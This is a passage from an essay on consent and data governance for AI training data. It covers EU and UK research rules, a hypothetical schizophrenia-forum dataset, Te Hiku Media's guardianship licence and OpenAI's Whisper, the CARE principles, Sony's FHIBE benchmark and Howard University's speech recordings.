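The Commission also proposed that data would not count as personal for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the people in it. A laboratory that received the forum posts with codes in place of usernames might then have argued that it owed the 8,000 people nothing. Member state governments rejected this change in their agreed position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data but would allow the use of sensitive data to train AI models, with new safeguards.

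Parliament has to settle its position before the final negotiations can begin. The privacy campaign group noyb based its *Ranking* on more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules. In its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* of November 27, Science Europe urged negotiators to define research by its methods, not by its expected contribution to innovation. The Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* on December 7 that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right, was split. For now, the forum team would still have to follow the existing rules.

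### United Kingdom: a broader exception

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act's main data protection provisions, including those on research, took effect in February 2026. The Act defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether or not it is commercial. British companies can therefore already rely on a definition as broad as the one European politicians are disputing.

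For the forum posts, the duty to inform people is much the same as in the EU. The team must tell the 8,000 people unless telling them is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research. It must then publish the information instead. The team can process data on their health for research in the public interest, with safeguards. It can't rely on the research rules if its work is likely to cause someone in the dataset substantial damage or distress.

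The Act makes more difference to people who gave their data to researchers directly. Suppose 500 forum users agreed to interviews about sleep, and the team later decided to train its software on the recordings. Before the Act, the team would have had to tell all 500 about the new purpose. Now it can publish a notice instead if telling them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The exception should not apply if the team has working email addresses for all 500, because writing to them would take an afternoon. The team would have a stronger case after ten years, when many of the addresses no longer worked. The Havasupai donors were in a similar position, since researchers already had their blood and later used it for a new purpose.

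The Act also lets people consent to an area of research when researchers can't yet specify every purpose. The consent must meet recognised ethical standards, and people must be able to agree to only part of the research, as far as its purpose allows. This is useful for long medical studies. But a consent form for "research on mental health" leaves nearly as much room for disagreement as the Havasupai form did, and participants will rarely decide what it covers.

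### The case for not telling people

Researchers often argue that asking for consent is impractical. Jones, Zahrah and Nurse (2024) accept in *Embedding Privacy in Computational Social Science and Artificial Intelligence Research* that this is usually true of large online datasets, but they do not think a platform's terms can replace consent, because few users read them. In Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch's study of 543 people, most ignored a social network's policies, and those who opened them generally spent just enough time on them to reach the accept button.

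The study by Waldek and colleagues shows why researchers might decide not to contact even a small group of people. One member of the team, a doctoral student, wanted to know whether people's online behaviour can show that they are moving towards far-right violence. The project used data that hackers had stolen from two websites, Iron March and Gab. Iron March was a neo-fascist forum with more than 1,500 accounts, and some of its members went on to commit violence. Gab is a social network where a man announced his intentions before murdering eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018. The Gab data included more than 40 million public posts and private messages.

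The ethics committee at Victoria University in Melbourne waived consent. The team had argued that asking the users for consent would require identifying them, which would further invade their privacy and conflict with Australian privacy law. Some users did not know that hackers had taken their data. Others might have left the movement, and a message could cause them shame or fear, or even draw them back. Committed members would probably refuse, because the research was meant to help prevent them from achieving their goals. Contact could also lead to harassment of the researchers, some of whom belonged to groups that the far right targets.

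In return, the team promised to replace usernames with codes, avoid quotations, study patterns instead of individuals, and report evidence of a threat to public safety. It also had to show that it could not get similar data elsewhere. Two other researchers, Nathaniel Poor and Roei Davidson, had decided against using stolen data from the funding site Patreon, because "we want this data but we don't need it".

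The argument that researchers would have to identify people to notify them is strongest when they have no way to reach an account, as with Iron March, which closed in 2017. On a working forum, the team can message BlueHeron42 without learning her name. The argument that notice could cause distress applies better there. A message saying that scientists have collected someone's posts because she has schizophrenia could frighten her, especially if paranoia is one of her symptoms, or reveal her diagnosis to a relative who sees it.

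Researchers can reasonably avoid asking extremists for consent when they expect them to refuse, because extremists could otherwise veto research into the danger they pose. The same applies to powerful people, such as a politician who spreads false claims and would probably not consent to a study of those claims. But any researcher who expects people to refuse could use this argument. Ricanek had terrorists in mind, who would not have consented either, but his team collected videos of transgender people. Expected refusal justifies collecting data without telling people only if the people in the dataset are the ones whose conduct or power is in question. The 8,000 people on the schizophrenia forum endanger nobody by posting, and if many of them would refuse, the team should treat that as a warning about its project.

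In *Balancing the Needs of Social Media Research*, Lenhart (2025) reports on interviews that she and Brandon Silverman conducted with 18 Americans who each had more than 25,000 followers. The interviewees knew that companies monitored them and expected little privacy, but they still wanted researchers to respect a decision to delete a post. Lenhart advises researchers to check whether a post is still online before reproducing it, and to weigh a person's decision to delete it against the need to hold powerful people to account.

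Most of these arguments also concern contact with individuals. Victoria University could have announced on its website, without identifying any users, that a team was studying the stolen data. An announcement might have attracted harassment, but the researchers accepted this risk when they published their paper. A good reason not to ask people for consent therefore does not always justify keeping them uninformed.

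### Public notice, opt-outs and community review

Mistakes are also harder to correct when people don't know that researchers have their data, because they depend on someone else to act. In 2016 two Danish graduate students published data scraped from the dating site OkCupid, including usernames, locations and details of people's sexual preferences. They replied to critics that the information was already public. The host removed the dataset after OkCupid made a copyright claim. In 2015 other researchers had published identifiable OkCupid data in a journal with the company's permission. They redacted it in 2021, after two outsiders persuaded them to.

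*Thinking Through and Writing About Research Ethics Beyond "Broader Impact"* (Sim, Brown and Hassoun, 2021) offers a checklist for researchers who can't get consent from everyone. It covers how researchers might still inform people, when and how those people can opt out, whom they can contact, and whether they can slow or stop the project.

Before copying any posts, the forum team could ask the moderators to display an announcement for a month. The announcement would name the university, explain the software and give an address for opting out. This would avoid sending people alarming personal messages. The team could repeat the announcement whenever it wanted to share the posts with another laboratory.

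The team would lose much less data by offering an opt-out than by asking everyone for consent. If 5 per cent of the 8,000 people opted out, the team would keep the posts of 7,600. If it instead used only the posts of people who replied to a request for consent, and 10 per cent replied, it would have the posts of 800 people, who might differ a great deal from the rest. Researchers who reject consent because it would ruin their sample therefore need a different reason to reject an opt-out.

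Opting out still has weaknesses. People who left the forum years ago would not see the announcement, and those who saw it and did nothing may not have agreed. The opt-outs would also form a list of people with schizophrenia, so the team should keep only what it needs to exclude their posts. If the team wants to quote ten people, it could ask them before publishing, even if asking 8,000 is impractical. Jones and colleagues mention this form of retroactive consent.

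Platforms could solve part of the problem, because they can already reach their users. Lenhart proposes that the law require them to notify people whose accounts have become prominent enough to be included in research access programmes. Such notices would work at least as well for ordinary users, who know less about who collects their posts, and researchers would not have to identify anyone.

Community review would let people with schizophrenia discuss the project before it began. The GDPR already provides some basis for this, since organisations assessing a risky project must, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. The team could invite forum moderators, patients and members of a patient organisation. They might point out that employers could misuse the software, or that slightly rewording the announcement would make it less frightening. They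 would not represent all 8,000 people, and they could achieve little if the team had already decided to go ahead. Some communities go further by controlling access through a group licence, as Māori broadcasters do with speech recordings.

Review by other scientists is easier to arrange. In *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, a report for the Computing Research Association, Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) treat informed consent as the normal requirement but accept that researchers may be unable to contact people whose data they collect from the web. They note that ethics boards often lack expertise in large datasets, and recommend that conferences set up separate ethics committees and require researchers to discuss consent even when they reuse old data. This could discourage people from using datasets like the copies of the Duke footage.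 But conferences review papers after the data has been collected, and their committees may not include anyone like the people in the data.

### Harm to people outside the dataset

Even if all 8,000 people on the forum had agreed to the data collection, a company could still run the software on the public writing of a woman who applied for a job there and had never visited the forum. If the software wrongly flagged her as ill because of patterns it learned from strangers, she might not get the job. In the EU she would have rights over what the company did with her own posts, but she could not object to the forum dataset, because she is not in it. The Havasupai who gave no blood had the same problem, since research on other members' blood could affect them too.

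Some people with schizophrenia might welcome software that helps doctors recognise the illness early, while others might fear that employers or the police would use it. Individual consent cannot settle this disagreement, because the software affects all of them.

In *Data Agency Theory*, Ajmani, Stapleton and colleagues (2024) propose judging consent procedures by their effect on groups. They define data agency as a person's capacity to shape what happens to the data she creates. A platform's terms or a university's consent form sets this capacity for everyone who agrees to it, so the paper treats consent procedures as institutional routines rather than private agreements. It adopts the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea that justice means ending institutional oppression of social groups. On this view, a just consent procedure reduces the dominance of data collectors over the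 people who supply the data.

To apply the theory, one identifies the groups involved, lists what each can do with the data, and compares them. Reddit can allow or refuse scraping, and companies with its permission can copy posts. Users can do neither, and can't withdraw their posts from existing copies. Ajmani and colleagues suggest letting users choose who may have their data for each profile or post. They are more positive about the consent forms that US ethics boards require, because people can learn about a study from them and refuse to take part. But the forms help less when researchers reuse the data without asking again, so Ajmani and colleagues recommend that researchers regularly update participants and let them withdraw.

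The theory explains why people can formally agree to something and still have almost no control over it. Crisis Text Line, an American suicide-prevention service, used people's conversations to train a customer-service chatbot for a commercial spin-off, and defended itself by pointing to its terms of service. Each person had agreed to the terms, but people in crisis had no way to negotiate them as a group. Under this theory, letting members of the schizophrenia forum opt out would be better than collecting their data without telling them, and asking for their consent repeatedly would be better still.

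However, the theory covers only two groups, those who supply data and those who collect it. The woman who lost the job belongs to neither, so a procedure could give forum users complete control and still ignore her. The theory also doesn't distinguish clearly between people who need more control and people who would use it to avoid scrutiny. The members of Iron March supplied their data and had no say in its use, but giving them a veto would have made the groups they threatened less safe. To judge the forum project fairly, a reviewer would have to add a third group, the people the software will describe, and consider how much power each group has outside the dataset as well as within it.

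## Māori speech data and the right of a group to decide

Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, have tribes that can decide together what happens to recordings of their language, te reo Māori, whereas nobody could have refused on behalf of all 8,000 people on the schizophrenia forum. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five tribes in the country's far north, used such recordings, which it does not release openly, to build software that turns Māori speech into text. In September 2022 the American company OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system that it had trained partly on Māori audio from the web, and Te Hiku objected.

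### How Te Hiku collected the recordings

Te Hiku began in December 1990 as a radio station. One of its programmes broadcast interviews with elders who had grown up speaking Māori, and the staff kept the recordings. According to *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), Te Hiku's account of its own history, elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions at a meeting in May 2013 that led the station into digital work. Staff later began transcribing the interviews by hand. This was slow, so in 2018 Te Hiku obtained public funding to teach a computer to do it, and worked with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

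Developers of speech recognition need recordings matched with exact transcripts. Te Hiku first recorded elders, because it most wanted to transcribe voices like theirs, but this did not produce enough speech. It then asked the public to read phrases aloud, so that each recording came with its text. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post by NVIDIA, the chip company whose software Te Hiku uses, reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read over 200,000 phrases. They produced more than 300 hours of speech, an average of about seven minutes each.

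*Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) puts the first training set at nearly 400 hours. The team then transcribed more of the archive and added English recordings because many speakers switch between the two languages. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) gives a later total of about 5,000 hours. Over the same period, the word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent. This rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives the accuracy as 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for bilingual speech.

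Te Hiku measured the fall in errors on a test set of 37 speakers that it made itself and does not share, so outsiders cannot check the result. It also does not judge the software by error rate alone. Many people in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", and say "hakarongo" for *whakarongo* (to listen). One new version of the software had a lower error rate but sometimes wrote *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua", which means nothing. A company that looked only at the average would probably have released that version, but the language specialists on the team held it back until the engineers had added more regional speech and fixed the problem.

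### What the guardianship licence allows

Te Hiku calls itself the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings, not their owner. It wrote a *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence that commits it to managing the data by *tikanga*, Māori custom, and to returning any benefit to the people the data came from. NVIDIA reports that Te Hiku ran the public campaign under this licence and may use the phrases only for the benefit of Māori people. Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* sets similar terms for voice recordings that people share through Rongo, a pronunciation app. Te Hiku may use these recordings to improve its own software, but only for purposes that fit the licence's values and help to revive, preserve and promote the language.

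A researcher who wants Te Hiku's recordings has to ask for them, and Te Hiku can agree, set conditions or refuse. Anyone can rely on an open licence without asking, as IBM did with the Flickr photographs.

Te Hiku also restricts how people use its tools. Kukutai (2024) explains in *Science* that developers who use its speech recognition through an API may not use it for surveillance, tracking or building collections of Māori text and speech. People who upload audio to Kaituhi, its transcription website, keep guardianship of it, but Te Hiku forbids anyone to use the site to build Māori datasets or language models.

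Te Hiku rejects open release because most Indigenous people lack the money and equipment to profit from open data, while large companies have both. It concludes in its licence that by opening everything, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world". Te Hiku itself depends on other people's openness, since it built its first model with free software from Mozilla and later ones with NVIDIA's open-source toolkit. A critic could object to this, but programmers choose to publish their code, and it doesn't contain recordings of their family members' voices.

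The licence is weaker as a form of informed consent. Te Hiku describes it as a "living license" that will change over time, and promoting the language could cover many projects that a volunteer in 2018 would not have imagined. The Havasupai consent form was similarly broad. Te Hiku's volunteers are in a better position than the Havasupai donors because five tribes own the station and can hold it to account, but they still have to trust future decisions.

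The old interviews raise the harder problem of secondary use. Some of the speakers in Te Hiku's archive were born in the late nineteenth century. A woman who talked about her childhood on the radio in the 1990s agreed to let listeners hear her, but is very unlikely to have agreed to her voice being used to train speech recognition. Te Hiku can argue that its purpose, passing the language on, has not changed, that elders supported the digital work, and that it considers each speaker's family and genealogy when it uses a recording. This is a good argument for collective consent, because many of the speakers have died and can no longer consent individually. It depends on the families still being able to object, and on Te Hiku listening to them.

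### Whisper's Māori audio

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on Whisper, describes a dataset of about 680,000 hours of audio with matching text, mainly from English-centred parts of the internet. Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that 1,381 of these hours were in Māori, more than three times what Te Hiku had for its first model. OpenAI released Whisper publicly but kept the dataset. OpenAI's researchers thank "the millions of people who were involved in creating the data" in their acknowledgements, but a Māori speaker cannot tell from the paper whether she is one of them.

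Whisper's training data includes 117,113 hours of non-English speech transcribed in the same language, but *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* does not list Māori among those languages. The Māori hours therefore seem to belong to the 125,739 hours that OpenAI labelled as translation, in which non-English speech is paired with English text. The researchers found that most of the supposedly Welsh audio in this category was English that their software had misidentified, so the Māori total may include similar mistakes. OpenAI could settle this by publishing a list of its sources.

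Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) published Te Hiku's objections in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* and wondered why Whisper had attracted so little attention when image generators that copied artists' work were causing an outcry. Willison (2023), a programmer and blogger, picked out their main questions: where OpenAI got Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from that data and release the result. The New Straits Times article *AI sparks concern about data sovereignty indigenous peoples* (2023) quotes the Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru as saying that "data is like our land and natural resources", but Te Hiku's questions about permission apply whether or not that comparison holds.

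Only OpenAI could remove the Māori recordings from Whisper's training. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the Hugging Face page for one version of Whisper, mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how their data could be used, and retraining the model without it. sanchit-gandhi replied that OpenAI had scraped the audio from the web and that nobody else could retrain the model because nobody else had the dataset. He suggested blocking the internal marker that tells Whisper to write in Māori. This would stop Whisper from transcribing Māori but would not remove what it had learned from the recordings. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku answered that the group was not asking for access to the data. "We want to know what data was used, where it came from", he wrote, and how OpenAI had obtained it. He was asking for notice, which would have taken OpenAI very little effort to give.

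OpenAI could also have asked beforehand. New Zealand had 21 tribal radio stations in 2021, so if much of the audio came from Māori broadcasting, writing to those stations would have reached many of the people responsible for it. The Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, a teaching exercise, notes that Māori had published principles for handling their data in 2018, four years before Whisper, and asks students whether anyone at OpenAI knew of them.

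### Indigenous data sovereignty and the CARE principles

Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty argue that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves under their own laws and customs, wherever it is stored, much as states regulate how organisations within their borders handle information. They cite Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), which recognises a right to control cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures. The Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga describes data as "a living taonga", or treasure. Its charter asks for Māori involvement in governing data repositories and for Māori-run infrastructure, which individual consent alone would not provide.

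The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles in 2019. They answer an earlier set of principles, FAIR, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share, while CARE is about the people it describes:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of the data.
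- **Authority to control:** they should be able to govern it through their own institutions.
- **Responsibility:** people who work with the data should show how their work supports Indigenous peoples.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first, from collection to any later use.

Whisper falls short of the four principles to different degrees. OpenAI can claim some collective benefit, because Māori speakers may use the software for free. But it gave Māori no authority over the recordings, and its secrecy about sources makes it hard for them to see how it used the audio. Of the four principles, Te Hiku most clearly meets the one on authority, because the five tribes own the organisation that holds the data.

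In practice, collective consent involves a series of decisions. Suppose a university wants 50 hours of Te Hiku's interviews to study how Māori vowels have changed. It would write to Te Hiku, whose staff would consider who is speaking, how the speakers are related to people living today, and whether anyone mentions something private. Te Hiku might release 40 hours for this study only and withhold the other ten. If the university later wanted to use the 40 hours to create an artificial voice, it would have to ask again. The researchers who kept the Havasupai blood never went back to the tribal council to ask about new uses.

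Researchers can hand over control after building something. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, has developed a synthetic Māori voice. According to Telkom University, he is not releasing it publicly and is discussing its future with Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the three tribes of a speaker named Katipa. Keegan said that guardianship should rest with them "rather than the university". A speaker's signature might be legally enough for a university. But people can use a synthetic voice to say things the speaker never said, even after her death, when somebody else will have to object for her.

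### Who speaks for Māori

Te Hiku answers to five tribes, but 84 per cent of their members live outside the Far North. The 2013 meeting was held in the Far North, among elders and native speakers. Someone with the same ancestors who grew up in Auckland speaking only English probably had no part in it. Te Hiku has also collected recordings of speakers from all over New Zealand. The 2023 census counted 887,493 Māori, according to a University of Waikato report on language models, and most of them belong to other tribes.

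According to Pulitzer Center reporting, each of those tribes has its own accents, idioms and local history, while textbooks often teach a single standard form. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that their test set favours the far north. If Te Hiku's software becomes the main Māori speech recognition, it may work less well for a speaker from another region, and she has no vote in the five tribes. Her own tribe might want to build a competing model. If it used Kaituhi to transcribe interviews with its elders, it would keep control of the recordings, but the ban on building datasets with the tool would stop it from using the transcripts to build that model without an exception. Te Hiku presumably had large companies in mind, but the ban as written covers everyone.

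Te Hiku gives other tribes more control over the broadcasts they share through Whare Kōrero, its platform for audio and video. NVIDIA reports that about 20 Māori radio stations use the platform and that each station decides who can see its material. Taiuru argues that the wider discussion has usually ignored traditional Māori models of ownership in favour of European views of Māori society, and proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's. People who agree that Māori should control Māori data can therefore still disagree about which Māori should control it and by what rules.

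Members of a single community can also disagree. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems*, warns that relying on a few people who seem representative can hide disputes and push aside members with less power. The paper concerns personalised chatbots, but Te Hiku's own data contains an example of the problem. For its test of mixed Māori and English speech, the team recorded ten men and three women, because natural switching between the languages was easiest to find at community gatherings, where by custom men usually do the speaking.

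### Members who disagree

The case where a member refuses although the group has agreed is easier, at least at the start. A woman who doesn't want to read phrases for Te Hiku need not sign up, and the project can manage without her. If she signs up and later changes her mind, Te Hiku can delete her recordings from its archive, and it hasn't given copies to the public. Removing the influence of her voice from a model already trained on it would be harder, as it is with Whisper.

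A group's right to decide is harder to apply when a member wants to share what the group wants to protect. Suppose a fluent speaker records herself for an open dataset because she wants every phone to understand Māori. Te Hiku's licence cannot prevent this, since it covers only what people give to Te Hiku and how they use its tools. But New Zealand law recognises the language itself as a treasure belonging to the Māori people, and some might conclude that she has no right to give it away on her own.

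That would take collective consent too far. The group has a strong claim over collections that people gave to it, and over material that many people made together, such as tribal histories. It has a much weaker claim over one adult's decision about her own voice. The two cases overlap when she wants to publish a conversation in which her grandfather talks about his family, because she would also be deciding for him and for them. A sensible rule would let her share her own side of the conversation and require the family's agreement for the rest.

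### Groups without tribes or trustees

Te Hiku had a tribal council, trustees and a meeting house where elders could pass a resolution, and its 30 years of broadcasting had earned people's trust. Transgender video makers and Black Twitter users have no such institutions. Another group cannot create these institutions or that trust by copying the licence, although Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to a practical guide for people who want to write their own.

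Such groups could still adopt part of the arrangement. A transgender health charity could invite people to donate transition videos, keep them on its own servers and consider each request for access. Donors would know whom to complain to, and the charity could refuse a project on defeating border checks while accepting one on passport photographs that no longer match their owners. Howard University has taken on a similar role for recordings of Black Americans' speech. But the charity would have authority only over donated videos. It could not consent for other transgender people, so its approval would not excuse a researcher who scraped their videos.

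This limit also protects members from self-appointed leaders. If a company could meet its obligations by finding one organisation willing to speak for all transgender people, it would probably choose the most agreeable one. Tribes have some defence against this because their members know who belongs and who holds office. In a loose community, it is better to treat consultation as advice and leave the decision about each video to the person who made it.

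### Whether refusal holds the language back

The best argument for sharing comes from OpenAI's results. Its researchers found that the amount of training data for a language predicts very well how accurately Whisper transcribes it, and wrote that targeted collection of data from rarer languages could bring large improvements. Whisper's large-v2 model got 38.5 per cent of words wrong on a Māori test, compared with about 4 per cent in English. If Te Hiku released its 5,000 hours of speech, Whisper and its competitors would probably understand Māori much better, and the roughly 71,000 highly proficient speakers could use the language with far more devices.

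Other developers are already building Māori speech models. Hugging Face's *Whisper Small Maori* is a smaller Whisper model that someone trained further on Māori recordings from FLEURS, an openly available dataset. Its error rate on FLEURS is about 30 per cent, roughly half that of the original small model. A small amount of open data therefore improved the model considerably, without any tribe's involvement.

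However, Duncan and colleagues examined the Māori part of FLEURS and found translated Wikipedia sentences with beginners' grammatical mistakes, read aloud by only four people, two of whom pronounced Māori poorly. As Te Hiku's model improved on the speech of elders, it got worse on FLEURS. A developer who used FLEURS to choose between models would have picked the one that transcribed the elders less accurately. Whisper's 38.5 per cent and Te Hiku's 10 per cent also can't be compared directly, because they come from different tests. Te Hiku has run Whisper on its own test set, but other researchers can't repeat the comparison.

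The quality of the tools matters more for a language like Māori, which many people learn as adults, because learners may copy mistakes that fluent speakers would notice. This is a good reason for Te Hiku to keep control of what its software produces, but a weaker reason to keep the recordings closed, since better open data would also improve other people's software.

Te Hiku's strongest answer is that people can benefit from the recordings without having copies. A teacher can transcribe an interview with Kaituhi, and a developer can build an app on the API, while the archive stays in Kaitaia. Te Hiku also showed that a small organisation can build its own system. Its model has about 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), compared with 1.55 billion in the largest versions of Whisper. Most Māori speakers therefore lose little by not being able to download the data. Independent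 researchers lose more because they depend on Te Hiku's cooperation, although Duncan and colleagues say that people working on Māori speech recognition do contact them and share tools.

The arrangement also relies on steady funding. RNZ, the public broadcaster, reports that the state agreed in 2019 to support Papa Reo, Te Hiku's main language technology project, for seven years from 2020, so the support is nearly over. Keegan's synthetic voice runs on computing power that a Wellington company donated for one year. If the money ran out, a closed dataset could sit on a server that nobody maintains, while an open one would survive wherever people had copied it. Te Hiku's history acknowledges that communities which withhold knowledge to protect it sometimes keep it from their own people, and so stop passing it on.

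Few small languages have a broadcaster with an archive, engineers and public funding. If the last 50 speakers of a language refuse a company's request to record them, the language may never be recorded. They might still refuse, because they would rather teach their grandchildren in person or don't trust the company with their stories. The company would be wrong to tell them that they must choose between open data and no recordings, because it could offer to leave the recordings with them.

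## Datasets built with informed consent

Most people in datasets have no tribe or broadcaster that could refuse on their behalf, so researchers who want their agreement have to ask each person. Sony did this for a collection of photographs, Howard University and Google did it for recordings of African American English, and researchers at the University of Maryland asked blind people whether to publish pictures they had taken. The people in these projects knew researchers were collecting their data and could refuse, but they had much less say over what the data was for or what software developers might build with it.

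### What people agreed to in Sony's dataset

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is a set of photographs for testing whether software that analyses pictures of people works equally well for everyone. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) report in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that it contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. About 45 per cent of the images come from Africa and 41 per cent from Asia and Oceania. The team includes Morgan Scheuerman and Wiebke Hutiri, whose audits of image and voice datasets found that the makers of such datasets seldom mention consent.

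Sony hired companies that recruit people online to supply and label data. The invitations had to state the project's aim and the pay range, and warn that strangers might misuse the published photographs, for example to make deepfakes. People then signed a consent form that covered publishing their images and biometric information, the permitted uses, and sending the data to countries that might protect it less well (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). Any friend in the picture had to sign too. Sony used an image generator to paint over strangers in the background and had staff check the results, whereas the wedding guests in IBM's Flickr photographs had no such protection.

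Sony told the vendors not to reward people for recruiting others or help anyone through the sign-up, because this could make people feel pressured or rushed. Workers on Google's 2019 face collection had already described hurrying people past the consent form.

All the project's documents were in English, and applicants had to answer two out of three language questions correctly. This made it more likely that people understood the form, but it shut out those who could have understood a translation. Sony also excluded residents of mainland China, California, Illinois, Texas and Washington State. Illinois has the biometric privacy law behind the lawsuits against IBM, so Sony probably meant to reduce its legal risk by leaving out some of the people best able to sue it.

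The vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to people in the photographs was 12 times that wage. Payments that large might tempt people to overlook the risk of having their faces in a public dataset. Sony reduced this danger by letting people withdraw later and keep the money.

### Withdrawal, purpose and categories

Someone who wants to withdraw from FHIBE can email Sony or use the project's website. Sony checks the person's identity, removes their pictures and, if it can, replaces them with similar ones. It then releases a new version and emails everyone who downloaded the old one to tell them to delete it, as their licence requires. Sony aims to handle requests within 30 days for as long as the dataset is available, and will not keep anyone's data for more than 20 years. Ricanek's laboratory also had a list of recipients, but apparently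 never asked them to delete anything.

Sony's system still relies on users following instructions sent by email. The company records who downloads the dataset and why, but does not track what they do with it afterwards. The consent form also warned that withdrawal would not affect publications or technology that others had already derived from the data. If a developer used a woman's photographs to find and correct a fault in a face detector, the improved detector could stay in use after she withdrew.

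Sony owns the dataset and decided what it is for. Companies may use it only to test software for bias or to train tools that detect or reduce bias. They may not use it to identify the people in it or to evaluate software for police work or emotion recognition. These limits protect the people in the dataset better than the licences on most scraped datasets do, but those people could only accept or reject the purposes Sony chose.

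People had more influence over how the dataset describes them. They reported their own ancestry, pronouns and natural skin tone, which in many datasets are strangers' guesses. A quality checker who disagreed with someone about her eye colour in a picture could add a second label but could not overwrite hers. People could also decline to answer some of the more sensitive questions. But Sony wrote the questions, and it chose to record pronouns instead of gender and ancestry instead of race. Participants could not persuade Sony to leave ancestry out of the dataset.

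### The cost of asking properly

Sony meant the dataset to set an example. The vendors delivered 28,703 images, almost three times as many as Sony published. Sony rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for not following the instructions, and another 5,855, a fifth of the total, because of problems with consent or copyright forms.

Some people also seem to have sent in pictures of others to earn the fee. Sony removed 3,848 images because it suspected this. It then chose 400 of the remaining 2,017 people at random, searched for their pictures online, and removed the 14 people whose pictures it found. At the same rate, a search would have found pictures of 50 or 60 of the people it did not check. A match does not prove theft, because people can submit photographs that they have also posted online. But FHIBE may include a few people who have never heard of it and so cannot use their right to withdraw.

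Xiang and colleagues suspect that fair pay made the fraud worse. Vendors paid more for hard-to-recruit groups, such as older people, which gave cheats a reason to submit pictures of them. Photographing everyone in person would have cost more and produced less natural pictures.

Sony paid the vendors about $308,500 and spent another $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and the platform. This comes to about $74 per published image, not counting the pay of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years.

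The pictures are also less varied than those in scraped datasets. People usually stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, which probably helps explain why many programs did better on FHIBE than on scraped test images. A developer who relied on FHIBE alone might overestimate a program's accuracy on a crowded street.

### Who controls the Howard recordings

Correcting an error often takes more data than finding it. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with Black Americans than with white Americans, partly because developers lack recordings of African American English. Google could not easily get these recordings from its own products. *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* (Heldreth, 2023) explains that many Black users change how they talk so that voice assistants will understand them, which means the recordings rarely contain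 their natural speech. Google therefore needed Black speakers to cooperate, which gave them power that the people in IBM's photographs never had.

Courtney Heldreth, a researcher at Google, approached Howard, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, and set up Project Elevate Black Voices with the computer scientist Gloria Washington. Howard would recruit the speakers and own the recordings. Google would provide the money and recording infrastructure and get a licence to use the data commercially.

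The Google and Howard team began in the summer of 2023 by sending questions to people's phones. *Google and Howard pair up to tackle racial disparities* (2023), in Howard's student newspaper The Hilltop, gives the example "How would you refer to this bowl of shrimp and grits?" People recorded their answers and sent them in, and about 200 had taken part by that October.

The team also travelled to several cities and held events where Black panellists who lived and worked there discussed technology and Black culture. Howard University announced in June 2025 that the events had let people ask "uncomfortable questions regarding data privacy" before the team invited them to record themselves for three weeks. Attendees could question the researchers and hear what their neighbours thought of the answers, whereas someone unsure about a consent form on a website usually has nobody to ask. Klassen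 and Fiesler's participants similarly advised researchers to get to know a community before studying it.

More than 530 people in 32 states recorded 600 hours of speech for a Howard University project and received up to $599 each, according to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech*. A Black-owned company transcribed the recordings.

Howard first shared the dataset only with researchers at historically Black colleges and universities, and said it would consider others later. It stores the recordings on campus servers. Washington told NPR's *With new research, your smart speaker might better understand African American English* (2023) that Google had agreed not to seek out the speakers, and that other companies using the data would have to accept similar rules.

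Google's licence is an important exception to the rule that Black institutions get priority. The Hilltop's later article *Howard And Google Partner To Improve Speech Recognition for Black Users* reported that only Google was using the dataset at that point, and that Howard was considering paid licences for other companies. Howard can refuse those companies, but it had promised Google access before recording began.

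Heldreth told Howard's student newspaper, The Hilltop, that "Black people should own that data". Howard's ownership moves towards this, but the speakers themselves do not own the data. Unlike members of the five tribes that own Te Hiku, a speaker in Alabama has no vote in the organisation that owns the recordings, and she can't decide which companies get a licence. The Hilltop's account of the licensing plans does not mention giving speakers a share of the income. Howard's announcement does not cover how speakers could withdraw, and a system Google had already trained on a speaker's voice would keep what it had learned from it.

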